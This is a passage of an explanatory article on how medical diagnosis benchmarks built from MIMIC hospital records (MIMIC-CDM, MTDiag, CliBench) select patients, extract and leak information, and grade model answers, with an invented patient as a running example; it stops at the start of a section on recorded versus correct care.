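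The model starts with the history of present illness, the doctor's account of how the symptoms began and developed. It can then request a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging, and a program looks up each request in the patient's record. When the model stops making requests, it gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The grader accepts any medically correct name for the disease and counts only the first diagnosis in the reply.

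### One invented patient

Suppose a 52-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with fever and two days of pain under her right ribs. Her record, much shortened, looks like this:

| Time | Entry | Carries the stay's *hadm_id*? |
|---|---|---|
| May 4, 14:30 | Blood test: white cells 13.1 (high), bilirubin 0.9 (normal) | No |
| May 4, 16:00 | Ultrasound of the abdomen | No |
| May 4, 20:00 | Formal admission to the hospital | Yes |
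| May 5, 06:00 | Blood test: white cells 17.4 (high), bilirubin 3.6 (high) | Yes |
| May 5, 11:00 | MRCP, a type of MRI scan that shows the bile ducts | Yes |
| May 6, 09:00 | Surgeons remove the gallbladder | No entry in the procedures table |
| May 7, 06:00 | First test of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation: 150 (high) | Yes |
| May 8, 12:00 | Discharge | Yes |

Her discharge summary lists acute cholecystitis, then a stone in the bile duct, then diabetes.

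### Choosing the patients

Hager and colleagues first searched the billing codes for the four diseases. They then checked the discharge diagnoses in each summary by hand and kept only patients whose first listed diagnosis was one of the four. The woman meets both criteria.

The written list is needed because a billing code does not show why the patient came. Someone who develops pancreatitis during a long stay for heart failure also has a code for pancreatitis. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), a project that turned about 300,000 MIMIC discharge summaries into tables, the average stay has 12.4 billing codes but only 3.3 written diagnoses. Because the codes are checked first, reading the summary can remove a patient whom the codes wrongly included, but it can't bring back one whose disease the coder left out.

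Hager and colleagues also removed anyone diagnosed with more than one of the four diseases. Gallstones are a common cause of pancreatitis, so the woman could easily have had it as well as cholecystitis, which would have excluded her. She would also have been excluded if her doctor had written "sepsis" above "acute cholecystitis". Each remaining case has one clear answer, which makes grading simple, but the benchmark leaves out patients with overlapping diseases, who are often harder to diagnose.

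### The history and the examination

The next step splits each discharge summary into sections and extracts the history of present illness and the physical examination. The software that removed names from the notes also removed parts of some headings. Schwethelm and colleagues cite a heading that reads only "Discharge" and a blank, which could introduce either the patient's condition or the place the patient went to. Their splitting program left 5,461 ambiguous cases, which they settled by hand.

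Hager and colleagues removed every patient whose history already named the disease. Most of these patients had been transferred from other hospitals, where doctors had made the diagnosis, so their Boston records lacked the first test results and also stated the diagnosis. The drawback is that transferred patients are missing from the benchmark. As described, the rule also excludes people who were never transferred. It would have excluded the woman if her doctor had written "ultrasound in the emergency department showed cholecystitis" in the history, and it would exclude a patient with a new attack of pancreatitis whose history mentions an old one.

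Filtering cannot remove the hindsight in a discharge summary. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that the summaries may leave out distracting observations, competing hypotheses and the uncertainty doctors faced at the time. If the woman had also mentioned a tightness in her chest that proved unimportant, the summary might omit it, and the model would then start from a simpler account than the emergency doctor heard.

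The examination section can leak information more directly. A summary often records one examination at admission and another at discharge, and MIMIC-CDM returns the whole section as one block of text. The woman's discharge examination might read "abdomen soft, four small incisions healing well", from which the model could infer that she has had an operation. Schwethelm and colleagues recorded the time point of each examination in their tables, so they could drop findings recorded only at discharge when they rebuilt the MIMIC-CDM cases.

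### Laboratory results from before the admission

The woman's first blood test has no *hadm_id*, so a program that matches on the stay alone would start with the next morning's results. Hager and colleagues therefore used a time-window join, which matches records by patient and time when the stay identifier is missing. They included everything from one day before admission until discharge, unless the record belonged to another stay. In SQL, the condition looks roughly like this, with *l* for the laboratory table and *a* for the admissions table:

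```sql
WHERE l.subject_id = a.subject_id
  AND l.charttime BETWEEN datetime(a.admittime, '-1 day') AND a.dischtime
  AND (l.hadm_id = a.hadm_id OR l.hadm_id IS NULL)
```

The window opens at 20:00 on May 3, so it includes the 14:30 test. But a one-day window is a guess about how long patients wait. It misses a test from 30 hours before admission and can include one from an unrelated appointment.

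The last condition, which excludes other stays, is important. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) reports on a dataset that attached MIMIC-IV diagnosis codes to chest X-rays without keeping stays apart. Only 36.0% of the X-rays have labels from their own admission, while 31.9% have labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. Relabeling each X-ray from its own admission changes at least one label for 10,707 images (36.8%).

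### Keeping only the first result

When a patient had the same laboratory test several times, Hager and colleagues kept only the first result, so that the model would get information from before treatment, as the emergency doctor did. For the woman, this keeps the white cell count of 13.1 and discards the later 17.4.

It also discards the bilirubin of 3.6. Bilirubin rises when a stone blocks the bile duct, and her doctors ordered the MRCP because of this rise. A model that requests her bilirubin gets the normal value of 0.9 and has less evidence that she needs the scan. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024), the page that distributes the data, lists as a limitation that the dataset does not properly capture how a disease develops or responds to treatment.

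The first value is not always early, either. The woman's C-reactive protein was first measured the day after her operation, and surgery raises it. Because the rule accepts a first value from any point in the stay, the program returns 150 as if it described her on arrival. The rule can also pick a value from too early in the time window. If a clinic had taken a routine blood sample that morning, before she felt feverish, the normal white cell count from that sample would have replaced the one from the emergency department.

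Hager and colleagues considered returning the most abnormal value, or the next value each time a model repeats its request, but rejected both because results taken further apart in time might point to different diagnoses. They also doubted that adding the time of each result would help, because the language models of 2024 reasoned poorly about time. A builder starting now might decide differently.

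### Answering the model's requests

A model's test request may read "CBC", "complete blood count" or "white cells", but the database has only numeric item codes. To match the two, Hager and colleagues wrote a dictionary of synonyms, abbreviations and common panels, such as the group of tests in a liver function panel. They extended it during initial testing until it covered every request the models made.

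The dictionary keeps models from losing points for their choice of words, but Hager and colleagues fitted it to the wording of the models they tested. If a newer model uses a name that isn't in the dictionary, the program returns "NA" even when the record has the result, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should check the log of unrecognized requests again.

Some requests fail because nobody did the test. The woman never had a CT scan, so a model that requests one is told it is unavailable and has to choose something else. Hager and colleagues defend this because the record contains what the doctors needed to reach the diagnosis, and because real hospitals also lack equipment at times. Still, a model with a sensible but different plan has a harder task than one that follows the doctors' plan. Which tests are available can also reveal what the doctors suspected. An MRCP in the record means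 that a doctor was worried about the bile ducts, and a model could detect this by asking which scans exist.

### Scans

Hager and colleagues applied the same one-day window to radiology reports, because many scans from the hours before admission have no stay identifier. They sorted the reports by body region and scan type, using keywords in the examination's name, and adjusted the keywords until they classified every report in MIMIC-IV correctly. They filed rare examinations under a broader type, so a model that requests an abdominal MRI of the woman receives her MRCP.

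Each report has a findings section, which describes what the radiologist saw, and usually an impression or conclusion, which often names the disease. Hager and colleagues kept only the findings, since the conclusion would have made the task trivial. For the woman's ultrasound, the model receives a description of a swollen gallbladder with a thick wall, stones and surrounding fluid, but not the diagnosis of acute cholecystitis.

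The rule prevents the model from copying the diagnosis, but the findings can still come close to revealing it. In 791 of 957 reports on patients with appendicitis (82.7%), the radiologist described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. A model that orders the right scan for these patients has little left to work out, because the description already contains much of the radiologist's interpretation.

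### Treatment, blanks and the final count

Judging treatment plans requires a record of what the doctors did. MIMIC's procedures table often leaves out essential procedures, including surgery, and it omits the woman's operation. Hager and colleagues therefore combined the coded procedures with the free-text procedures section of the summary, which lists "laparoscopic cholecystectomy" (keyhole removal of the gallbladder) for her. With the codes alone, the benchmark would have recorded her as needing no operation.

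The grader checks a specific treatment only for patients who received it and whom the model diagnosed correctly. Of the 957 patients with appendicitis, 808 had their appendix removed. Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, diagnosed 603 of those 808 correctly and recommended the operation for 97.5% of the 603. The reference answer is what one team of doctors did, so the check doesn't cover patients who should have had an operation but didn't get one.

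A final cleaning step replaced any remaining mention of the patient's primary diagnosis with "___", the mark that MIMIC already uses for names and other identifiers. If the woman's examination notes had included "tenderness consistent with cholecystitis", the model would read "tenderness consistent with ___". A capable model may still infer the missing word from the context. As Hager and colleagues describe it, the rule does not extend to words that imply the diagnosis, such as "cholecystectomy". It also leaves the names of other diseases in place, so "no evidence of appendicitis" followed later by "consistent with ___" narrows the possible diagnoses. Because removed names have the same mark, nobody can tell from the finished text which blanks hide a diagnosis.

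Finally, Hager and colleagues removed patients who lacked either laboratory tests or abdominal imaging, as they had already done for patients without a physical examination. This prevents many requests by the model for results that aren't in the record, but it also excludes patients whom doctors diagnosed without imaging. Pancreatitis, for instance, can often be diagnosed without imaging when the pain is typical and pancreatic enzymes are high.

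| Disease | Patients |
|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 957 |
| Cholecystitis | 648 |
| Pancreatitis | 538 |
| Diverticulitis | 257 |
| Total | 2,400 |

These patients have 138,788 laboratory results and 5,959 radiology reports in total. Hager and colleagues made a second version, MIMIC-CDM-FI (for "full information"), which gives the model the history, the examination, the relevant laboratory results and all abdominal imaging at once, so the model acts as a second reader of a finished investigation.

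### How solvable the cases are

Hager and colleagues had clinicians solve some of the cases rather than check whether each diagnosis was right. They picked 80 patients at random from the full-information version, 20 for each disease. They mixed in 20 other patients, with gastritis, urinary tract infections, acid reflux or hernias, so that the doctors wouldn't notice that only four diseases came up.

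Four hospital doctors diagnosed the same 100 patients in random order. Three were residents in Munich with two to four years of experience, and the fourth was a senior doctor in Delaware with 29 years. Of the 80 patients from the benchmark, the residents diagnosed an average of 87.5% correctly and the senior doctor 92.5%. Three of the four got all 20 appendicitis cases right.

Most of the cases can therefore be solved from the information left after the benchmark was built. The American doctor disagreed with the reference answer on six of 80 patients, and the residents disagreed on an average of ten each. Some of these disagreements will be the doctors' mistakes. In others, the rules may have removed the decisive evidence, or the discharge diagnosis may have been doubtful. The doctors gave diagnoses but did not judge the reference answers, so it is unclear how many disagreements each cause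 explains.

The sample is also small. Each patient counts for 1.25 percentage points, and a score of 74 out of 80 is compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 97%. The residents were at a further disadvantage because they weren't used to American abbreviations, and Hager and colleagues had to write these out for them.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

On the same 80 patients, the original study's five models scored 16 to 25 points below the doctors. All five were based on Llama 2, because the rules for MIMIC data barred Hager and colleagues from sending the records to services such as GPT-4. On the whole set, the models did worse when they had to request tests themselves. The table lists these scores beside later ones for the full-information cases, which Schwethelm and colleagues rebuilt from their own tables.

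| Model | Year of test | Everything given at once | Model requests tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 2024 | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| WizardLM (70B) | 2024 | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| OASST (70B) | 2024 | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| Clinical Camel (70B) | 2024 | 73% | could not follow the format |
| Qwen 3.5 (2B) | 2026 | 82.0% | not tested on these cases |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 2026 | 86.7% | not tested on these cases |
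| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 88.7% | not tested on these cases |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2026 | 90.4% | not tested on these cases |

The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Qwen 3.5, with two billion parameters, now beats every model that Hager and colleagues tested, although theirs were 35 times as large. Newer models have mostly overcome the weaknesses they described in 2024. Their models often could not determine whether a laboratory value was within its printed reference range, and could process only about 2,400 words at once, so long cases had to be summarized first.

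Schwethelm and colleagues found that every model did at least as well on the rebuilt text as on the original. Removing the discharge examinations therefore did not lower the scores, which is reassuring. The result may also mean that the original extraction had lost or garbled some useful text.

The 2026 scores are close to the doctors' average of 88.8%, but they aren't directly comparable because the mix of patients differs. The doctors' 80 patients were split evenly among the four diseases, while 40% of the full set has appendicitis, the disease the doctors found easiest. A model that got 98% of appendicitis cases right, 85% of cholecystitis and pancreatitis cases, and 70% of diverticulitis cases would score 88.6% across all 2,400 patients but 84.5% as an average over the four diseases. Doctors would probably also score higher on the full mix than on the even one.

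*MedGuideX* (2026) changes the test further. It uses 1,000 of the full-information cases, 250 for each disease, and a language model decides whether each answer is correct. Because the patient mix and the grader differ from those of Schwethelm and colleagues, scores from the two versions can't be compared to rank models.

*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called DxEvolve on the original 80 patients, using the harder form of the task, in which the model requests its own tests. DxEvolve reached 90.4%, compared with the doctors' 88.8%, even though the doctors had received everything at once. The difference is little more than one patient in 80. Unlike the doctors, DxEvolve could also look up short lessons that it had stored from each case while working through the rest of MIMIC-CDM beforehand. Those lessons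 came from one hospital and covered the same four diseases as the test.

Schwethelm and colleagues also built a larger interactive benchmark, with 10,000 MIMIC-IV cases and 19 diseases, including pneumonia, heart attack and urinary tract infection. A model has to name the exact examination or test it needs, and it receives only that result. Gemini 3.5 Flash diagnosed 87.9% of cases correctly. Qwen 3.5 2B diagnosed 51.3% correctly, compared with 82.0% when it was given all the information at the start. However, the prompt lists the 19 possible diseases, which a doctor in an emergency department would not have.

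### MTDiag: from emergency visits to conversations

In MIMIC-CDM, the model reads a doctor's account of the patient. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can get the facts by questioning the patient. Its dataset combines 1.3 million synthetic cases, 415 published case reports and 68,346 patients from MIMIC-IV. The model under test, called the examiner, starts with only the patient's main complaint and asks questions until it commits to a diagnosis.

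Another language model, trained to write as ordinary users do, writes the patient's replies in advance from the facts of the case. During the conversation, a separate model picks the reply that fits the examiner's question. This keeps the simulated patient from introducing new symptoms partway through.

Chouayfati and colleagues wanted patients who could plausibly have typed their complaints into a chatbot instead of going to the hospital. They started from 425,087 emergency visits, which they divided into visits that ended with the patient going home and visits that led to admission:

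| Visits left after each step | Sent home | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| All emergency visits | 222,071 | 203,016 |
| Start of the filters below | 222,006 | 60,847 |
| Usable pain score | 218,902 | 56,189 |
| No ambulance, and pain of 8 out of 10 or less | 137,896 | 23,245 |
| Not in the most urgent triage category | 135,623 | 22,059 |
| At least one diagnosis code | 74,761 | 22,059 |
| One visit per patient | 49,440 | 18,906 |

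The reason for the ambulance rule is that ambulances are expensive in the United States, so people who call one probably have an emergency and would not consult a chatbot first. A triage nurse gives the most urgent category to patients who need resuscitation. Chouayfati and colleagues also dropped visits in which the nurse wrote something like "unable" instead of a pain score.

These rules are blunt. The woman with cholecystitis stays in if she came by car and rated her pain 7, but is excluded if she rated it 9, although she could describe her symptoms well. When a patient has several visits, Chouayfati and colleagues prefer one with a MIMIC-CDM record, because it has the richest data. They count 1,645 such visits at that step, compared with 2,400 in MIMIC-CDM, so the earlier filters probably removed about a third of its patients.

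For the remaining patients, MTDiag uses MIMIC-CDM's text rather than its own extraction. Chouayfati and colleagues describe these histories as free of leakage, because Hager and colleagues had removed cases that name the disease and had cut the radiologists' conclusions. This claim is too strong, since a history written after the diagnosis can still point towards it. Any errors in MIMIC-CDM's extraction also carry over into MTDiag.

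### Turning symptoms into concepts

MTDiag maps each symptom to a UMLS concept in two stages. MedspaCy finds the terms, then QuickUMLS picks the most similar entry in a local copy of UMLS and stores a similarity score. Chouayfati and colleagues had first tried MedGemma, Google's medical language model, but it produced identifiers that do not exist. UMLS's own search service also did badly, because exact searches missed too many terms and looser ones ranked entries highly just for sharing some letters with the query.

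The concepts are also used for grading. The same two programs process the examiner's questions, so a grader can check whether the examiner asked about the symptoms that matter for the disease. For example, if a headache is caused by giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, an examiner who asks only about stress and screen time gets no credit for covering the relevant symptoms. A correct diagnosis reached that way counts as luck.

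A mapping error in the patient's record changes the case, and one in the examiner's question changes the score. A high similarity score shows that two strings look alike, but not that they mean the same thing. Chouayfati and colleagues give no error rate for the mapping.

### What the physicians checked

Chouayfati and colleagues call MTDiag "physician-validated" but give readers little evidence for judging that label. They say practicing medical professionals informed the design but do not report how many physicians checked the cases, how many cases the physicians looked at, or how often they agreed with each other. They also tested no models as examiners, so there are no scores that might expose faulty cases.

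The reference answers also differ in quality. For the 18,906 admitted patients, the answer is a diagnosis from the end of the hospital stay. For the 49,440 patients who went home (72% of the total), it is the emergency doctor's preliminary diagnosis, which no later investigation confirmed. MTDiag records which kind of answer each case has, so users can score the two groups separately.

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* reports its validation more fully. Three medical doctors compared extracted items with the original notes, using 171 records for each of ten sections, and two doctors independently reviewed 50 of each 171. The doctors made 13,744 decisions in all. Accuracy ranged from 92.2% for selected test results to 99.8% for allergies.

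These figures describe single items, and a patient case contains many. For past medical history, the doctors agreed on 90.4% of items, but on every item in only 56.0% of the records. Accuracy for past medical history is 95.2% per item, with about 12.5 items per patient, so if the errors were independent, only about 54% of the histories would be completely right. Most errors won't affect a diagnosis, but reporting only item-level accuracy makes a benchmark's cases look more accurate than they are.

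### Selection bias

Both benchmarks keep only a small part of the patients they start from. In MTDiag, the largest loss among admitted patients comes before the listed filters, when the number of visits falls from 203,016 to 60,847. This is apparently mainly because at least one of the hospital's final diagnoses must match one from the emergency department. Chouayfati and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to expect a model to find, from the first complaints, a disease that the emergency doctors could not identify either. They acknowledge that this rule may skew the data in the model's favour.

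A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. The rule keeps about 30% of the admitted visits. Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of these correctly, but only 60% of the others, where the emergency doctors' first impression was wrong. Its accuracy over all admitted patients would be 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60, or 69%, but its benchmark score would be 90%. The rule also excludes the patients for whom a second opinion would have been most useful.

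Excluding visits by patients who came by ambulance or had severe pain is easier to defend, because it follows from the question MTDiag was designed to study. This step removed 59% of the remaining visits that led to admission and 37% of the others. The results may hold for people who walk in with moderate complaints, but they provide little evidence of performance on heart attacks and strokes, for which a wrong answer does the most harm. Old and frail people probably arrive by ambulance more often, so they are likely to be underrepresented too.

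MIMIC-CDM has a different problem, because Hager and colleagues selected its patients by their final diagnosis. Every patient has one of four diseases, whereas many people who come to an emergency department with abdominal pain have none of them. A model that diagnosed appendicitis whenever the pain was in the lower right abdomen would do well on MIMIC-CDM but would send healthy people to surgery. Hager and colleagues reported accuracy for each disease separately, and warned that any measure that counts false alarms could mislead on a set like theirs. Their figures measure how often a model recognizes appendicitis in patients who have it, but not how often it wrongly diagnoses appendicitis in other patients.

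### One hospital

Every real hospital patient in MIMIC-CDM and MTDiag went to the same medical center in Boston. Both benchmarks therefore reflect that hospital's habits, including which scan its doctors order first, which blood tests they take routinely and which abbreviations they use. Hager and colleagues used American guidelines to judge the models' plans and do not know how far their results apply to other countries. MTDiag's synthetic cases and published reports add rarer diseases, but no records from another hospital.

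Ren and colleagues also tested DxEvolve at a second hospital, on 293 patients of the Chinese PLA General Hospital, using English translations of the records and the lessons the system had stored from Boston. Overall accuracy was similar to that on MIMIC-CDM, but the system did worse on appendicitis and cholecystitis and better on pancreatitis. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because the two hospitals investigate and document these diseases differently. The stored lessons still helped there, even for liver abscess and urinary tract infection, which are not among MIMIC-CDM's four diagnoses.

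## Billing codes as the answer key: CliBench

Hager and colleagues used billing codes only to find patients for MIMIC-CDM, and then checked the written diagnoses by hand. Checking by hand is practical for four diseases but not for thousands. A builder who wants to cover every disease can use the codes themselves as the answer key, because the hospital has already assigned them to nearly every stay. *CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) does this with MIMIC-IV, and also treats the doctors' first orders as the correct answers for tests and treatment.

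### Four tasks from the tables

CliBench has about 1,000 hospital stays for each of four tasks:

| Task | What the model reads | Reference answer | Average answers per stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Patient profile, admission record, laboratory results and radiology findings from the stay, codes from the previous stay | All diagnosis codes billed for the stay | 13.0 |
| Procedures | Patient profile and admission record | First procedures after admission | 2.4 |
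| Laboratory orders | Patient profile and admission record | First tests after admission | 47.1 |
| Prescriptions | Patient profile and admission record | First drugs after admission | 18.4 |

Each task has its own standard coding system: ICD-10-CM for diagnoses, ICD-10-PCS for procedures, LOINC for laboratory tests and ATC for drugs. The "first" orders are all those recorded at the earliest time within 24 hours after admission. Ma and colleagues left out later orders because doctors choose them after seeing earlier results. If a model would have started with a different test, the record can't show what the result would have been.

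CliBench's rule counts from the formal admission, which often comes after care has started. The invented woman with cholecystitis had her first blood test in the emergency department at 14:30, and the hospital admitted her at 20:00. Under this rule, the reference answer for her first laboratory orders would be the tests at 6:00 the next morning. The grader would then compare a model's plan for a new patient with follow-up tests for a patient whose doctors already had results.

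Ma and colleagues made each admission record by removing the sections of the discharge summary that describe later events, such as the discharge examination. They refined the removal rules on 1,000 sampled records, and an expert in clinical language processing checked every admission record in the test set. They report no similar check of the billing codes.

CliBench also selects stays to cover 21 hospital services, 37 types of care unit and every chapter of the code system. Rare conditions therefore make up a larger share of its cases than they would on an ordinary ward.

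### Scoring a near miss

A model may answer in codes or in plain language. If it answers in plain language, a program compares the meaning of its reply with the definitions of all codes and picks the closest. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this matching is sometimes wrong.

The grader then compares the two lists of codes at several levels, from broad to exact. Suppose the bill lists E11.22 (type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease) and the model answers E11.21 (type 2 diabetes with diabetic nephropathy, or kidney damage from diabetes). The last column shows the F1 score of GPT-4o, the best model in the study, across the whole test set.

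| Level | Billed code at this level | Possible answers | Model's E11.21 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases | 21 | Right | 73.2 |
| Category group | Diabetes | 283 | Right | 55.3 |
| Category | Type 2 diabetes (E11) | 1,910 | Right | 42.0 |
| Subcategory | Type 2 diabetes with kidney complications (E11.2) | 12,053 | Right | 32.1 |
| Full code | With diabetic chronic kidney disease (E11.22) | 94,739 | Wrong | 27.6 |

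If the bill also lists pneumonia and the model finds it, the F1 for this patient is 100 at the first four levels and 50 at the last. Many doctors would hardly distinguish the two diabetes codes, so exact matching is too strict here. The upper levels can be too lenient, since E10.22, the same kidney disease with type 1 diabetes, would still count as correct at the first two levels, although confusing the two types could endanger the patient.

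Scores also depend on the number of possible answers. The top level of the laboratory task has only two, and nearly every model scores above 99. At the most detailed level, GPT-4o scores 17.2, while Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a phone, scores 21.8. One likely reason for these low scores is that MIMIC stores each measurement separately. A doctor who orders a complete blood count creates separate rows for hemoglobin, platelets and other values, but a model that writes "complete blood count" names only one item.

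The newest models Ma and colleagues tested date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. No doctors took the test, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4o's 27.6.

### A more forgiving use of the same key

Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, compared 18 models from six companies on 1,000 random MIMIC-IV admissions with 14,403 diagnosis codes in total. They had first planned to match codes directly, but their extract from the database lacked the patient's history, physical examination and electrocardiogram (ECG), which some diagnoses depend on. For example, atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is hard to recognize without an ECG.

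They therefore had another language model grade each code. It first checked whether the tested model had named the condition or a closely related one. If not, and the grader found that the data could not have supported the diagnosis, it dropped the code from the score. It also dropped codes that are not diagnoses, such as homelessness.

Gemini 2.5 came first with a hit rate of 97.4%, or 5,767 of 5,921 codes. The hit rate excludes the other 8,482 codes, 59% of the total. Gemini found 40% of all recorded codes.

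The grader excuses only codes that a model missed, so the denominator differs by model, from 5,045 codes for o4-mini to 5,921 for Gemini 2.5. This can change the ranking. Llama 4 Scout found more codes than Claude 4 Opus (5,113 against 5,061) but has a lower hit rate (93.4% against 95.2%) because the grader excused more of Claude's misses.

The choice of grader also affects the hit rate. GPT-4o's was 99.5% in one run graded by GPT-4 Turbo and 93.0% over three runs graded by GPT-4.1. GPT-4 Turbo counted ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, as found because the tested model had mentioned heart failure, which can lead to it. No clinician reviewed the grading.

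Sarvari and Al-fagih did not report precision, because a diagnosis missing from the bill may still be correct. Their scoring therefore does not penalize a model for listing many doubtful conditions, as long as its answer stays within the length limit.

Both studies tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their results help show the effect of these choices. The model's hit rate of 93% corresponds to 35% of all recorded codes, while its recall on CliBench's full codes is 32%. The inputs and matching rules differ, so the similarity between 35% and 32% may be partly chance, but it suggests that much of the gap between scores of 93 and 28 comes from which codes each study counts.

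### Codes without support in the text

The hospital's coders read the full chart, including progress notes missing from the public release, so a code may be based on a note that is not available to models. For this reason, *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls MIMIC-IV unsuitable as a reliable benchmark for automatic coding, though it still uses the dataset for training.

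Llama 3.3 searched the discharge summaries for a passage supporting each of 1,765,371 code assignments. It found one for 78.2% and none for 20.6%. The remaining replies could not be parsed.

The share for CliBench could be higher or lower. Its models also receive laboratory results, which can support a code for low potassium that is missing from the summary. But CliBench removes the parts of the summary written with knowledge of the whole stay, which often state the diagnoses. Unsupported codes probably explain only some of the low scores, since a perfect reader of the full summaries could find about 78% of the codes.

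A verdict of "no evidence" can be wrong. In *MDACE* (2023), professional coders marked the passages in hospital notes that justify each code. In many cases one coder found evidence that another had missed, and both later agreed that it belonged. Coders train to find sufficient evidence, not all of it, and a language model may overlook passages too. Human reviewers checked a sample of 4,645 passages from Zhang and colleagues' final collection and judged 97% plausible. But these passages had already passed a language model's filter, and the sample contained none of the "no evidence" verdicts.

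Bills also leave out conditions that patients have. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020) compared the diagnoses listed in MIMIC-III discharge summaries with the billed codes. It found that some frequent codes appeared to be undercoded by up to 35%, mostly codes for conditions unlikely to be the main reason for the stay. In CliBench, naming a real but unbilled condition lowers a model's precision score.

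Even an answer key written by experts can have gaps. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from an outpatient benchmark in which a patient sprained her wrist by hitting a pole while playing tennis. Their model gave the code for the sprain, plus codes for the collision and the sport, which are consistent with the coding guidelines. The key contained only the sprain code, so the other two counted as errors.

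### How removing unsupported codes changes scores

In the University of Cologne study *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels*, Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan tested how unsupported codes affect automatic coding. They gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 a discharge summary, its billed codes and alternative codes from the same ICD categories. For each billed code, the model decided whether the note supported it, quoted the evidence, and suggested a replacement if the evidence pointed to a better code.

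Abu Dayeh and colleagues drew 10,000 summaries from about 122,000 and compared the resulting labels for 9,528 of them. They kept only summaries with 5 to 10 codes, partly to stay within DeepSeek's input limit. The average stay has more than 12 codes, so the sample leaves out many of the patients with the most complicated illnesses.

They then trained and tested six existing coding models on three versions of the labels:

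| Labels | Effect on F1 compared with the original codes |
|---|---|
| Original billing codes | (baseline) |
| Supported codes only | Higher for all six models |
| Supported codes, some replaced by better ones | Higher for two models, lower for two, about the same for one; the best model scored lower than with supported codes only |

Abu Dayeh and colleagues conclude that coding models perform better than published scores suggest. This is plausible, but they tested each model against the same version of the labels it was trained on, so the test changed along with the training. Dropping every code that DeepSeek could not find in the note removes wrong labels, but it also removes correct ones that are hard to find, which makes the test easier.

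They give no overall percentage of unsupported codes in their text and leave a manual check of DeepSeek's verdicts for later work. So the best available rate is Zhang and colleagues' 20.6%, which also comes from a language model.

### Labels from human readers

Another option is to ignore the codes and have people read the notes. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) did this to compare 46 models on 180 admission notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland and 200 MIMIC discharge summaries. Readers marked 29 conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, as present or absent in each note, which gave 11,020 labels. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 72.5.

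A medical student labelled the NIH notes, and a first-year radiology resident labelled the MIMIC notes. A senior radiologist supervised both and spot-checked their work. No note had two independent readers, so Mukherjee and colleagues could not measure inter-rater agreement. They acknowledge that some labels may be wrong.

Because each hospital had its own reader, nobody can separate differences between the hospitals from differences between the readers. The resident marked peptic ulcer disease in 47 of 200 patients (23.5%), and the student in 8 of 180 (4.4%). The resident marked anemia from blood loss in 53 patients, and the student in 1. The Boston patients may have been sicker, or the resident may have applied a looser standard. If the standard was looser, a model that read the notes correctly would lose points.

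The prompt also did not tell the models to separate current conditions from past ones, so a model could reasonably answer yes or no for a patient whose ulcer healed years ago. The score of 72.5 therefore reflects model errors, label errors and different readings of the question.

### Codes that give away the outcome

CliBench uses the billing codes from a hospital stay as the answer key. Other researchers have given these codes to a model as part of the patient's data. This causes leakage if the model has to predict something about the same stay, because the final list of codes includes events from the last day of the stay.

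In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well diagnosis codes predict death in hospital. They used 422,534 stays in MIMIC-IV, of which 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. They trained three common types of prediction model on each stay's diagnosis codes alone and tested them on patients not in the training data.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three models scored between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used the same database and many more kinds of data.

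The codes with the most weight include cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which is treatment to relieve suffering, often near the end of life. In one model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220. A doctor who wants a warning on the first day doesn't have these codes yet.

Codes for minor conditions can also leak information. In another model, the code for a minor injury to the surface of the eye was the 17th most important. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians may document such problems mainly when a patient is stable.

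To find out how common the practice is, they reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, starting with the most cited from each year. Ninety-two predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, and 37 of those (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, for example, predicts death in hospital from patient characteristics and the codes of each admission. The documentation of both databases warns against using the codes this way.

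The review does not show how much the codes inflated each result. Some codes, such as those for diabetes, describe conditions that doctors knew about from the start. Hospitals often flag which conditions were present on admission, but coders add the flags after assigning the codes, so the flags do not solve the timing problem. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only data that the hospital's system stored before the prediction. In MIMIC, this limits researchers to codes from earlier stays.

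CliBench follows this rule, since its diagnosis task includes only the codes from the patient's previous stay. But chronic conditions appear on one bill after another, so a model can get part of the answer by copying the old codes, including any that were wrong.

### Recorded care and correct care

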